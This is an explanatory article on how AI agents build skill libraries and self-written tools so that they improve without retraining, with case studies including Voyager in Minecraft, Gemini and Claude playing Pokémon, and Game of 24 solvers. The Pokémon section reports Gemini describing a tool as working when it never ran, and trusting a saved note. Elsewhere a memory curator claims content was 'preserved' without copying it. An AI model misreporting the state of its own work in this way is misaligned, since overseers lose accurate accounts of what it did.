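# Skill libraries and self-written tools: how AI agents gain lasting ability without retraining

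## What does it mean for an AI system to improve without retraining?

A skill library is a collection of reusable procedures that an AI agent keeps in files outside its language model, with a way to find the right one for a task. An agent here is a language model working in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as running a program or querying a database, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as text. The surrounding software, called the harness, builds the text that the model reads, runs the tools (programs the agent can call) and manages the files. The agent may have written some of those tools itself on an earlier job. If an agent works better this week than last because of such files, its ability has grown even though nobody has retrained the model.

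The usual way to improve a language model is to train it again, which is slow and expensive. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) describe a gradual shift away from relying on retraining. Developers first tried to improve ability through the model's parameters, then through the wording of prompts, and now increasingly through the software and files around the model. All three approaches remain in use, and even the most elaborate software still depends on the model it surrounds.

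### Weights, context and training

A language model is a neural network, and its weights are the numbers inside it, often many billions. During training, an algorithm shows the network text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, and a model is called frozen if its weights do not change while the agent learns. The context does change from one use to the next. It is the text the model can read while it produces an answer, including the user's request, standing instructions and the results of earlier actions. Context has a limited length and by default disappears at the end of a session.

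Developers usually follow this training on text with reinforcement learning. The model makes attempts at tasks, a grader gives each attempt a numerical reward, and an algorithm changes the weights so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more probable. A common algorithm is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Any such method needs a yardstick for what counts as a good reward on a given task. The older method PPO trains an additional network, a critic, to estimate it. GRPO drops the critic, has the model attempt the same task several times and uses the group's average. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) gives the usual formula for the "advantage" of attempt i in a group of G attempts with rewards r:

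A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Suppose a model tries four times to repair a faulty program, and one attempt passes the tests (reward 1) while three fail (reward 0). The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. GRPO then makes the successful attempt more probable and the failures less probable, with a clipping rule that discourages large changes in a single update. If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no learning signal. Because GRPO relies on comparing attempts within a group, practitioners often run it with far more attempts per prompt than other methods, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

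Distillation also changes the weights. Developers collect outputs that a model produced using a lot of computation or a long, helpful context, then train a model to produce the same outputs without the extra computation or context. The trained model can be the one that produced the outputs or a different one.

### Two routes from experience to behaviour

An agent's behaviour can be written as a policy, π_θ(a | s, c), which is the probability that it takes action a in situation s, given weights θ and context c. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) use similar notation to point out that, for a fixed architecture, experience can influence later behaviour by two routes, the weights θ or the context c. Training methods such as GRPO and distillation change θ. When an agent reads its notes from yesterday, θ stays the same but c changes, and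 this also changes the probabilities of its actions.

*Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) spells out the context route for a series of attempts. Before attempt t, the context holds some rendering φ of each earlier trajectory τ (the full record of an attempt) and its reward r:

C_t = (φ(τ_1, r_1), φ(τ_2, r_2), …), up to attempt t − 1

The policy π_θ(· | q, C_t) for task q therefore changes with t while θ stays fixed. Methods differ mainly in φ, which determines what they keep from each attempt and in what form.

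Each route has drawbacks. Text in the context needs no training and can help on the next task, as Mirtaheri and colleagues point out, but the window has limited room for different experiences, and the model has to process the text again at every use. Weights take up no context, but updating them takes a lot of compute, and an update that helps with one task can hurt performance on others.

An external store is any lasting record outside the weights that the agent can write to and later read or run. It does not open a further route into the model. A file on disk has no effect until the harness puts some of it into the context or runs it. *Memento-Skills* (2026), which presents an agent that rewrites its own skill files, expresses the arrangement as a sum over the items c in a store M_t:

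π(a | s, M_t) = Σ_c μ(c | s, M_t) · p_LLM(a | s, c)

Here μ is the rule that selects an item for the situation, and p_LLM is the frozen model's behaviour given that item. Since p_LLM is fixed, improvement has to come from better items or better selection among them. A good library can still fail, because a useful skill contributes nothing if μ never selects it.

### The premise that gains vanish unless someone trains them in

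Language models often do better on a hard problem when they use more inference-time compute, meaning more computation while answering. They may reason at greater length, produce many answers and take a vote, or search through alternatives. The premise at issue here, in its strongest form, is that the gain on that problem is lost when the run ends unless somebody trains the result back into the weights.

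Game-playing programs provide good evidence for this. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to play Go. A network proposed moves and estimated the chance of winning. A search procedure ran the network thousands of times to look many moves ahead, which produced much stronger play but took much more computation. Training then pushed the network towards the moves that the search had rated best, and the cycle repeated with the improved network. After 40 days and 29 million games of self-play, the system had an estimated Elo rating (the standard measure of playing strength) of 5,185 with search. Without search, the same network rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional. The network retained the strength it had gained through training, but the other 2,130 points were available only while the search was running.

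Language agents also start from scratch each time if they have nowhere to save what they learn. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a systematic review of agent skills, describe a coding agent that has debugged the same type of error a hundred times and approaches the next case as if it were new. Gallego (2026), in *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool*, similarly objects that systems which criticise and revise their own answers repeat the process for every query, often arriving at the same corrections. One remedy is to train the results into the weights. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) compares this to a practised routine becoming automatic, and predicts that it will help more in stable environments than in changing ones. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning in language models a "huge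 huge problem", and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed.

Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* that extra computation "typically" leaves no lasting change once the inference ends. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Continual Learning in Transition* that it "usually" leaves the system unchanged after a query. Both surveys allow for exceptions in systems that save information. Niu and colleagues count prompts and external memory as part of the model's state, so in their terms an agent that updates its memory has moved from scaling to learning.

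### A program saved on Monday

Suppose an agent has to total a supplier's invoices on Monday. The files mix two date formats, and the tax column changes position from month to month. After forty steps, including several mistakes, the agent has a short program whose totals match a few that a clerk worked out by hand. It saves the program to disk and adds a one-line description to an index. The session ends and its context is lost. On Tuesday, a new session starts with the same weights and a new batch of files. The harness puts the index in the context, and the agent finds the program and runs it to get the totals in one step. If someone then deletes the program, the agent will have to repeat the forty steps on Wednesday.

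An agent that writes a program on Monday and saves it to disk can use it again on Tuesday, even though its weights haven't changed. Improvements can therefore be kept on disk, as well as in the weights or the current run. Code has a further advantage over notes because only its description has to be in the context. The program itself runs on an ordinary processor and never passes through the model.

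Someone who holds the premise can answer that the agent has kept a result but gained no ability, since it is no better at bookkeeping and the program would fail if a supplier used a third date format. This is a serious objection, though it concedes that something useful outlasted the run. It goes too far if it treats the program as a stored answer, because the program can handle invoices that did not exist when the agent wrote it. How much further such programs can generalize is an empirical question.

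One could also defend the premise by defining "distillation" more broadly. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) uses the word for knowledge that an agent retains in its parameters, in reusable artifacts or in its harness, provided that the knowledge remains available in later episodes. Under that definition, Monday's program would count as distilled, and the premise would mean only that gains vanish unless something preserves them. The premise is worth testing only if "distillation" means training the weights.

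### What an external store can hold

Program code is the most rigid kind of store. *TalentRL* (2026) lists executable stores such as those of Voyager, a Minecraft agent that wrote its own skills, and of the tool-making systems LATM and CRAFT. An agent can test a program before saving it, and a deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. But a program can break outright when a file format or an interface changes.

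Written procedures are instructions in ordinary language. ExpeL extracts lessons from several trajectories, and AWM condenses trajectories into workflows. A procedure can cover steps that call for judgement, such as deciding whether an invoice looks like a duplicate, and the model can adapt it to cases the text does not quite fit. Procedures are less reliable, however, because the model has to read the instructions and may follow them differently from one use to the next.

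In prompt optimization, an automatic search revises the model's standing instructions and keeps the versions that score better. Promptbreeder, an early system, uses a language model to mutate both the prompts and the instructions for mutating them. An agent typically looks up a written procedure when a task calls for it, whereas an optimized prompt is present on every task for which it was tuned.

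Raw trajectories are unsummarized records of an agent's attempts. Mirtaheri and colleagues used them in their experiments so that the quality of a summary or retrieval system would not affect the comparison with weight updates. Trajectories keep details that nobody recognized as important at the time, but they are long. Once they fill the space allotted to them, the harness has to remove old attempts or stop adding new ones.

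Real systems mix these forms. *Memento-Skills* stores each skill as a folder with a specification, prompts and code, and revises the folder after failures. Jiang and colleagues define a skill broadly enough to cover such mixtures, as a tuple S = (C, π, T, R). C is a condition for when the skill applies, π is the procedure (a policy for this one job), T determines when to stop, and R is an interface with a name, inputs and outputs. For the invoice program, C would pick out files from that supplier, and R would take a folder of files and return a total. A raw trajectory contains an example of π, and the model has to work out the rest.

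The idea is much older than language models. In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) extended STRIPS, a planning program for a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute, so that it could save and reuse its own plans. In their example, the robot has to close a particular window and turn off a particular light, and plans to push a box to the window and climb on it. (The example was hypothetical, since according to a footnote the robot could do neither task.) The system replaces the named objects in the plan with variables and stores the result in a table that records what each step requires and achieves. If it later has to close another window and lock a door, it can reuse the window-closing steps as a single "macro action", which shortens the planning. *DreamCoder* (2020) combined a growing library with a neural network. The system solved tasks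 by writing small programs, then alternated between two "sleep" phases, one that added reusable abstractions from those programs to its library and one that trained the network to predict which components a new task would need. DreamCoder therefore improved through both its library and its network's weights, whereas STRIPS improved only through its stored plans.

### Four senses of "lasting"

Claims that an agent has learned something permanent without training can mean quite different things:

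- The gain survives the session. A fresh session with the same weights and the same store does better than one whose store is empty. The invoice program passes this test easily.
- The gain accumulates over tasks. An agent with a hundred tasks behind it is better than one with ten, which requires new entries to add to the old ones without crowding them out or making them harder to find.
- The gain carries over to new tasks. What the agent stored while solving some problems helps with others that it has not yet attempted. A fair test has to score the agent on each task before it can store anything from that task, as Mirtaheri and colleagues do.
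- The gain survives a change of model. The files still help when the operator replaces the model that wrote them with a newer or cheaper one.

An agent can meet some of these criteria and fail others. A store of answers to past questions would survive the session and grow with every task, but it would be useless for anything new. Weight updates persist across sessions without any retrieval, but later training can overwrite earlier learning (catastrophic forgetting). An operator also cannot simply copy an update into a model with a different architecture, whereas any model that can read a file's text or call the program in it can at least try to use it.

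## How did a Minecraft agent build its own library of skills?

Voyager is an agent that plays the video game Minecraft by writing small programs and saving the ones that work. Wang, Xie and colleagues built it around OpenAI's GPT-4 (*VOYAGER*, 2023). They used GPT-4 only through text queries, so the model's weights never changed. Anything Voyager learned had to go into its library of saved programs or its lists of completed and failed tasks.

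Minecraft has no fixed goal, but players need simpler tools to get the materials for better ones. A player starts with bare hands, collects wood and makes a wooden pickaxe, which can mine stone. A stone pickaxe can mine iron, and an iron pickaxe can mine diamonds. Wang and colleagues used this sequence, called the "tech tree", as one of their measures of progress.

### From a proposed task to a stored program

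GPT-4 first proposes a task. Its prompt sets the aim of discovering as many different things as possible, and lists the bot's inventory, health, surroundings, and completed and failed tasks. The task has to be new but not too hard. The prompt also rules out building and placing things, because Voyager receives no images and could not check the result. A cheaper model, GPT-3.5, supplies background by asking and answering questions about the game.

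GPT-4 then writes a JavaScript function for the task. The function controls the bot through Mineflayer, an open-source programming library, and through ready-made actions that Wang and colleagues built on it, such as `mineBlock`, `craftItem` and `killMob`. The harness runs the function and collects game messages and code errors. In one example, the program tries to make a stone shovel, and the harness collects a message that the bot needs two more planks for the sticks. The message goes into the next prompt, and GPT-4 adds steps to get a log and cut it into planks. In another example, the program fails because it refers to an acacia axe, which does not exist in Minecraft, and GPT-4 replaces it with a wooden axe.

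A second GPT-4 instance judges whether the task is done, based on the task and the bot's state after the program has run. For many tasks it relies on the inventory, so a piece of rotten flesh counts as proof that the bot killed a zombie. If the task isn't done, this instance gives advice, and GPT-4 rewrites the program using the feedback, the errors and the advice. After four rounds without success, the harness records a failure and GPT-4 proposes another task, though it can return to the failed one later.

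A program that passes the check enters the library. GPT-3.5 writes a short description d_i of program p_i, and an embedding model turns the description into a vector e(d_i), a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The library stores the pair (e(d_i), p_i). For each new task, GPT-3.5 drafts a general suggestion for solving it. The harness combines the suggestion with the latest feedback from the game, embeds the result as a query q, and puts the five programs whose vectors best match q into GPT-4's prompt. In the notation of *Memento-Skills*, this search corresponds to μ, the rule that selects an item from the store.

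Voyager repeats the search in each of the four rounds, so a message about missing planks can bring up a skill for making planks. Wang and colleagues tested the search on 309 samples. It ranked the right skill first in 80.2% of cases and among the top five in 96.5%.

### Skills that call simpler skills

GPT-4 uses retrieved programs as examples, and its new code can also call them by name. One of Voyager's stored skills, `catchFiveFishSafely`, first checks whether the bot has a fishing rod and calls `craftFishingRod` if it doesn't. It then looks for water, walks to it and fishes five times, trying again whenever the game cancels a cast. GPT-4 could write this function without working out again how to make a rod. Wang and colleagues argue that building new skills from old ones compounds the agent's abilities over time.

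Voyager's prompt asks for generic functions, but GPT-4 only partly followed that instruction. The numbers in `catchFiveFishSafely`, `mineTenCobbledDeepslateBelowY0` and `smeltFiveRawIronV2` are fixed in the code, so catching six fish requires a new function or a second call.

Another stored skill, `craftWoodenPlanks`, contains a bug. It checks which type of log the bot is carrying and, if it finds none, calls `mineWoodLog` to get one. But it never updates the variable that records the log type, so after mining it looks up the planks for a log still recorded as missing and passes the crafting function an item with no name. A bot that already carried logs would never reach the faulty lines. This shows a weakness in Voyager's acceptance test (the check a new skill must pass before it enters the store). The test judges the outcome of one run from one starting state, so a program can pass even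 if whole branches of its code have never run.

### What the library contributes to the results

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three earlier agent designs that they adapted to Minecraft. ReAct alternates reasoning with actions, Reflexion adds reflection on failures, and AutoGPT splits a large goal into smaller ones. They report that Voyager found 63 different items over 160 prompting iterations (rounds of asking the model for code), 3.3 times as many as the other agents. The abstract of the journal version, *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), gives the figure as 3.1. Voyager also made its first wooden tool 15.3 times faster than AutoGPT, the only other agent to make any tools.

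These ratios compare whole systems. AutoGPT had no skill library, no judge, and no curriculum that suggested suitable tasks. Wang and colleagues also ran Voyager with only the library removed, which allows a much narrower comparison. The figures below are mean iterations, so lower is better, and the last column divides the third column by the fourth.

| Task | AutoGPT | Voyager without library | Voyager | Speed-up from library |
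|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden tool | 92 | 7 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Stone tool | 94 | 9 | 11 | 0.8 |
| Iron tool | 135 | 29 | 21 | 1.4 |
| Diamond tool | 0 of 3 runs | 0 of 3 runs | 102 (1 of 3 runs) | – |
| New world: diamond pickaxe | 0 of 3 runs | 36 (2 of 3 runs) | 19 | 1.9 |
| New world: golden sword | 0 of 3 runs | 30 | 18 | 1.7 |
| New world: lava bucket | 0 of 3 runs | 27 | 21 | 1.3 |
| New world: compass | 0 of 3 runs | 26 | 18 | 1.4 |

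Without its library, Voyager still made a wooden tool about 13 times faster than AutoGPT (7 iterations against 92), so most of the full system's 15.3-fold speedup comes from something else. This is expected because the library is nearly empty after six iterations. With the library, Voyager took slightly longer to make stone tools but made iron tools 1.4 times faster, and one run reached diamond tools. Wang and colleagues also report that the version without a library tended to level off in the later stages of exploration, which fits the idea that the library helps only once it contains some skills.

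Other parts of the system mattered more. Replacing the curriculum with randomly ordered tasks cut the number of items by 93%, and removing the judge cut it by 73%. Using GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 to write the code gave 5.7 times as many items. The headline figures are therefore mostly evidence that a sensible order of tasks, a check on success and a strong model help.

The four tasks in a new world test the library better because Voyager starts them with a full one. Wang and colleagues emptied the bot's inventory, placed it in a fresh world and had GPT-4 break each task into subgoals. Voyager succeeded in all twelve attempts with its library and in eleven without it, and the library made it 1.3 to 1.9 times faster. The skills carried over to the new world, but the tasks closely resembled earlier ones, since Voyager's exploration runs had already produced a diamond sword, a clock and a bucket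 of water.

AutoGPT failed all twelve attempts on its own. When Wang and colleagues gave it Voyager's library, it succeeded in four, making one diamond pickaxe, one golden sword and two compasses. So the skills were useful to an agent with a different harness. Both agents ran on GPT-4, so this doesn't show whether the same skills would help a different model.

### How far to trust the comparison

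Every cell in the table rests on three runs, and some of the runs varied a great deal. Iron tools took 21 ± 7 iterations with the library and 29 ± 11 without it. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the standard error of the difference is

√(7²/3 + 11²/3) ≈ 7.5

The gap of 8 iterations is about the size of this error, so chance could easily produce it. The gap for the compass is also 8 iterations, but those runs varied much less (18 ± 2 against 26 ± 3), so the gap is nearly four standard errors. The compass is the clearest evidence for the library, and the golden sword is noticeably weaker evidence.

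The 15.3-fold speedup is based on AutoGPT taking 92 iterations to make a wooden tool, with a spread of ± 72. Wang and colleagues also credit all three AutoGPT runs with wooden, stone and iron tools, but their list of items from its first run includes no tools. Unless the two results come from different runs, the baseline is even less reliable than the spread suggests.

The setting also made the task easier. A single call to `mineBlock` finds nearby blocks, walks to them and collects them, so Voyager's skills don't have to handle key presses or pixels. The bot also keeps its inventory when it dies. GPT-4's training data included text about Minecraft, and Wang and colleagues found a wiki of the game optional because even GPT-3.5 had good knowledge of the rules. The library mostly holds working code for things already covered in the model's training data, which is useful but a weaker form of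 learning than discovering how an unknown world works.

The judge is also a language model, and it sometimes failed to recognise spider string as proof that the bot had beaten a spider. A mistake like this keeps a good program out of the library, and wrongly judging a failed task a success would add a bad one. The number of iterations is also an imperfect measure of computation, because an iteration with five retrieved programs in the prompt uses more text than one without. This problem affects comparisons of library systems in general.

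### Gemini plays Pokémon with tools of its own

In 2025 much of the public interest in game-playing agents moved to Pokémon, a series of role-playing games with mazes, puzzles and turn-based battles. That February, David Hershey of Anthropic started a live stream of the company's model Claude playing Pokémon. Independent developers followed with streams of GPT and Gemini, as Mint's *How playing Pokémon became the ultimate test of AI’s intelligence* reports.

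The first Gemini run relied on human help with its tools. According to Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the agent could call a pathfinder and a boulder-puzzle strategist, each a separate instance of Gemini with a specialised prompt. The strategist became available partway through the run, after Gemini had solved two of the four boulder puzzles in one dungeon and slowed down on the others.

In *Continual Harness*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe later runs in which they replaced the human-written specialists with general tools that let Gemini define its own sub-agents (model instances with a narrower job), run code and edit a notepad. Gemini used these tools to build pathfinders and battle advisers, and to write out a truth table for a puzzle with several switches. It completed Pokémon Yellow Legacy on hard mode in August 2025 and Pokémon Crystal in November.

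In Yellow Legacy, the agent kept rewriting its battle adviser during the Elite Four, a series of fights at the end of the game. It lost to the champion three times before winning. The adviser's instructions grew, shrank to something simple, then grew again into a master routine that called several smaller checks. These runs had no control group, so they cannot show how much the rewriting contributed.

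The same run also shows how a self-written tool can go wrong. Gemini planned to use a game command called Fly to reach the Power Plant, but kept overshooting entries in a menu. It deleted an older tool, wrote a new one called `fly_menu_navigator` and saved a note to trust the new tool's output. The harness would run the tool only if the agent's list of buttons contained the word "tool". Gemini entered "Down" instead, so the game's cursor moved down and the tool never ran. Gemini still described the tool as working in its reasoning.

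Gemini sent the same faulty request 842 times in a loop that lasted 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours. It escaped when the cursor had passed every destination and returned to the start. The Power Plant had never been on the list. Lasting notes can preserve mistakes as well as lessons, and this one made the agent less likely to check.

### A controlled test of self-written harnesses

Karten and colleagues then automated the process and tested it against simpler alternatives. In their system, Continual Harness, an agent starts with only the screen, a text map of the visible area and the buttons. At regular intervals, the same model, in a second call, reads the recent trajectory and edits the agent's prompt, sub-agents, skills and memory. It turns action sequences that worked into skills and repairs skills whose code raised errors, while the game continues.

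They tested the system on Pokémon Red and Emerald with three sizes of Gemini 3 model and at least three runs per condition. With the largest model, Pro, the agent reached all 31 of Emerald's milestones at a median cost of $130. The same model with the bare interface reached 98% of them for $215. Comparing by cost, with the edits included, avoids one weakness of Voyager's comparison by iterations. The smallest model, Flash-Lite, did worse with the system, reaching 13% of milestones or less in every self-editing condition, compared with 20% with the bare interface. Results for the middle model, Flash, varied too much to show a clear advantage.

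The skills that helped most were for finding routes. Early in a run, the best of these skills produced paths nearly 50% longer than the shortest possible one, but this excess soon fell below 10%. Based on this improvement, Karten and colleagues attribute most of the overall gain to the skill library. According to their logs, the agent never used most of the skills it wrote, and most of its calls and repairs went to a small set.

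The researchers also loaded the final skills, sub-agents and notes from one run into a new one. On Emerald, nearly every skill the new runs called was inherited, but they advanced at about the same pace as runs that started from nothing. The paper gives conflicting accounts of Red. In the main text, runs in which the agent could keep editing what it inherited progressed faster at every milestone. In the appendix, those same runs fell behind both the fresh runs and the bare interface, after the agent largely stopped using the inherited sub-agents and wrote less reliable ones. The benefit of carrying skills over to a new game is therefore less certain than the benefit within a game.

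### Claude's notes and a coached decision model

In its public Pokémon runs, Claude mainly kept written notes. The personal blog post *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased* quotes a description of an earlier version of the harness, in which Claude kept a knowledge base and a second "critic" Claude helped maintain it. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red more than a year after the stream began. By then the operators had removed the critic and the earlier limits on memory files, according to a discussion under *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*. Full runs are too long and expensive to repeat, according to the same discussion, so nobody knows how older models would have done with the newer harness. The EA Forum post *On getting unstuck* describes gradual gains in memory, spatial reasoning and other abilities, and attributes only some of them to the surrounding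 tools. Claude's win is therefore poor evidence for the value of notes, although it does show that a strong model could eventually finish the game without a critic maintaining its notes.

In September 2026 a developer used Claude Opus 5 to help another model play a game, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*. The model, Jev, produces no text and only picks from a list of options. Whenever Jev got stuck, Opus 5 read the game log and rewrote the options and the facts attached to them. It did this, for example, after Jev had walked into the same closed entrance 53 times. The changelog reached 474 entries, most of them pairing a failure with a fix, and Jev finished the game. The developer and viewers also contributed. Most of the recorded improvements were edits made outside the model that was playing.

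### Four agents defeat the Ender Dragon

Agents have since gone much further in Minecraft than Voyager did in its single diamond run. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026), Faldor, Singh and Raileanu placed four agents in a new world and asked them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. Like Voyager, the agents controlled their players by writing Mineflayer programs, but they didn't have the extra actions that Wang and colleagues gave Voyager. They succeeded after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths.

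Nobody gave the four agents a skill library or a curriculum, but their general instructions told them to build reusable tools and record lessons in a shared memory. Instead of a searchable database like Voyager's, they used notes and functions that stayed loaded from one program to the next. They kept 42 such helper functions. One counter that made leftover code from a timed-out program stop itself appears in 1,519 programs, more than half of the total. Nineteen minutes into the run, one agent warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting. A helper function with the fix then appeared in 655 programs across all four agents.

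The agents accumulated written lessons in the same way. The dragon killed the players 69 times, and between attempts the agents recorded rules such as approaching it only while it perches. About 21 hours in, one agent realised that crystals on top of tall pillars kept restoring the dragon's health, and found it could reach them by stacking dirt. The team destroyed all ten crystals over the next few hours, and the dragon died 39 minutes after the last one was destroyed.

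The reuse counts are better evidence than Voyager provides that an agent will keep using what it writes. They do not measure how much the helpers saved, because Faldor and colleagues report only one run and no comparison run without shared notes or persistent functions. The model also had extensive prior knowledge of Minecraft, the difficulty was set to Easy, and Mineflayer reported blocks hidden behind solid rock. The run cost about $520 at list prices.

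Faldor and colleagues mention two other projects that had recently beaten the dragon with more preparation. In one, a single Claude Opus 5 agent played on Normal difficulty with 37 high-level tools. The other paired a planner with an action-selection model and played on a fixed map where monsters posed less of a threat.

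## How do agents write, test and store tools outside games?

Agents that do coding, web or office work can build up tools much as Voyager does. After finishing a task, the agent extracts a reusable part, tests it, stores it with a description and calls it when a similar task comes up. Voyager could check most of its results against the player's inventory, but these agents often have no such record, so a faulty tool can go unnoticed for a long time.

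### From a finished task to a stored tool

An agent might have to copy last month's orders from a supplier's website into a spreadsheet. It logs in, sets a date filter, reads three pages of results and writes the rows. This takes thirty actions, including some mistakes.

Before the agent makes a tool from this trajectory, it needs to know that the attempt succeeded. For coding tasks, it can often run a test suite that came with the project. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When the World Is the Test Suite* that such tests are easy to run and repeat, whereas programs that control robots have no equivalent. Much office work has no test suite either, so a model may have to judge the result. Li and colleagues cite a benchmark of robot tasks on which the best of thirteen automatic judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. This figure is the average of the share of successes and the share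 of failures that a judge identifies correctly, so guessing would give 0.5. If a judge identifies 77% of successes and 77% of failures correctly, and one attempt in five succeeds, more than half of the attempts it approves will be failures. A spreadsheet may be easier to judge than a robot's grip, but it would still look fine if the last page of orders were missing.

The agent then turns the useful steps into a function, perhaps `get_orders(supplier, start_date, end_date)`. It has to decide which details apply every time and which applied only on that occasion. If the code always reads three pages, it will miss orders in a busier month that fills more. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found similar faults in programs written by Voyager and by ASI (Agent Skill Induction), a system that extracts functions from successful trajectories. Many were fixed sequences of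 moves copied from a single attempt.

ASI tests a new function by having the agent solve the same task again with it, and keeps the function only if the agent succeeds. Huang and colleagues ran ASI with and without this test on simulated electricity experiments. The test raised the average success rate, particularly early on, by keeping broken functions out of the library. But like Voyager's check, the test covers only one case, so it would miss the fixed page count. It also can't be used on tasks that can't be repeated, such as sending a payment.

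An agent can avoid both problems by testing a function on old records. SpeedRunner, Huang and colleagues' system, tested its function for reading instructions on examples from earlier episodes. The test showed that phrases like "go to X after you pick up Y" give the steps in reverse order. A version of SpeedRunner that couldn't run code missed this problem, which affected 6.7% of episodes. Mathematics allows much stricter tests. LEGO-Prover collects lemmas for later proofs and uses a proof checker to verify each one.

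Good tools can still get lost in storage. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite a shared memory after each problem, and sometimes a model just wrote that the previous content was "preserved" instead of copying it. According to Cloudflare's *Agent Skills* documentation, the company's software keeps the first skill it finds under a given name, skips any others and logs a warning. A corrected version stored under the same name might therefore never run.

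Finally, the agent has to find the tool and call it correctly. Suzgun and colleagues report that poorly chosen examples from memory sometimes confused GPT-4o on science questions. A tool that copies orders from a supplier's website may also be out of date if the supplier has redesigned the site. A crash would alert the agent, but if the new order page includes cancelled orders, the tool will copy them without reporting an error.

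### A solver for the Game of 24

In the Game of 24, a player makes 24 from four numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing, using each number exactly once. For 7, 7, 8 and 11, one answer is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). Suzgun and colleagues gave language models 100 of these puzzles, with a memory that carried over from each puzzle to the next.

In the simpler version of their system, the model answers problem x_i using the current memory M_i. A second call to the same model, the curator, then revises the memory:

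y_i = Gen(x_i, M_i)

M_{i+1} = Cur(M_i, x_i, y_i)

The curator is never given the correct answers, so it has to judge which methods worked. In the other version, the system looks up the three most similar earlier problems, along with the model's answers to them, and the curator revises the memory before the model attempts the new problem.

A language model can easily go wrong when it tries combinations by hand, but a program can simply try them all. Four numbers have at most 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. There are three gaps between them, each with a choice of four operators, which gives 4³ = 64 possibilities. The numbers can be bracketed in five ways:

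((a ∘ b) ∘ c) ∘ d, (a ∘ (b ∘ c)) ∘ d, (a ∘ b) ∘ (c ∘ d), a ∘ ((b ∘ c) ∘ d), a ∘ (b ∘ (c ∘ d))

The program therefore has at most 24 × 64 × 5 = 7,680 expressions to check, which takes an ordinary computer a fraction of a second. With 7, 7, 8 and 11, it has to check only half as many, because swapping the two sevens changes nothing. The code has to skip divisions by zero and allow for rounding, since 8 / (3 − 8/3) equals 24 exactly but usually comes out slightly different in floating-point arithmetic.

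GPT-4o found a brute-force solver in Python early in the sequence. The curator stored it, and GPT-4o used roughly the same code on the puzzles that followed. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Condition | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 10 | 12 |
| Detailed instructions and Python, no memory | 19 | 10 |
| Similar past answers pasted in unedited | 6 | 11 |
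| Memory revised after each puzzle | 93 | 14 |
| Memory revised before each puzzle, with retrieval | 99 | 14 |

Better instructions account for only 9 points of GPT-4o's increase from 10% to 99%. With those instructions and the ability to run Python, but without the memory, it solved just 19% of the puzzles. The other 80 points came from keeping the solver and improving the way the model reused it. Pasting in old answers didn't help, perhaps because the model rarely had a working solver to copy.

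Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same memory system but kept doing the arithmetic itself instead of writing a solver, so the curator had none to store. The memory can preserve a good method only after the model finds one. The puzzle also suits a curator without an answer key, since anyone can check a proposed expression by calculating it.

The gain carried over only to new puzzles of exactly the same type. Suzgun and colleagues likewise conclude that their method works best when the problems have a similar structure.

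### Code and written instructions

The main advantage of code is that the model has to work out a method only once. GPT-4o worked out the search, and the solver then ran it for every set of numbers. Written instructions are easier to adapt, but the model has to reason through the steps again each time it uses them.

Suzgun and colleagues also tested memories made up largely of written strategies on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 7 of the 30 problems from 2024 with a plain prompt, 11 with the detailed instructions and 15 with the memory that it revised after each problem. The memory's gain of four problems over the instructions is small. On a larger set of 133 problems, the detailed instructions alone raised the score from 6.7% to 30.1%, and the better of the two memory systems raised it to 40.6%, so most of the improvement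 on that set came from instructions that the researchers had written.

Claude also used more computation with the written strategies, averaging 1,831 tokens (word fragments) per problem on the 2024 set, compared with 370 with the plain prompt. Some notes may have done harm. GPT-4o's score on a set of engineering questions fell from 53.2% to 44.0% when it used the memory it revised after each question.

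### What stored programs save

Huang and colleagues compared the costs of code and prose in a study that appeared in August 2026. They used three simulated worlds that agents navigate through text: ScienceWorld, which has school science experiments; BabyAI, where an agent fetches objects on a grid; and Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft. They tested five agents:

- ReAct learned nothing between episodes.
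- The prose agent had a model rewrite its prompt after every ten episodes.
- ASI added functions to its library but never revised them.
- Voyager also only added functions, and took part only in Crafter.
- SpeedRunner had a coding agent revise its library after every ten episodes.

SpeedRunner's coding agent writes small programs to search the saved trajectories, then adds, edits or deletes functions. In Crafter, for example, it noticed that a function for travelling to resources often returned "not found", and wrote another that searches the surrounding area first. It can also mark a helper function as private, so that other functions can call it but the acting agent doesn't have to read about it.

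The learning agents trained on 200 episodes. The researchers then tested them on 30 new ones and repeated the whole procedure three times. No agent could retry an episode, so the researchers removed ASI's acceptance test. All the agents used GPT-5.4-mini in the main comparison, and the cost of an episode in dollars was:

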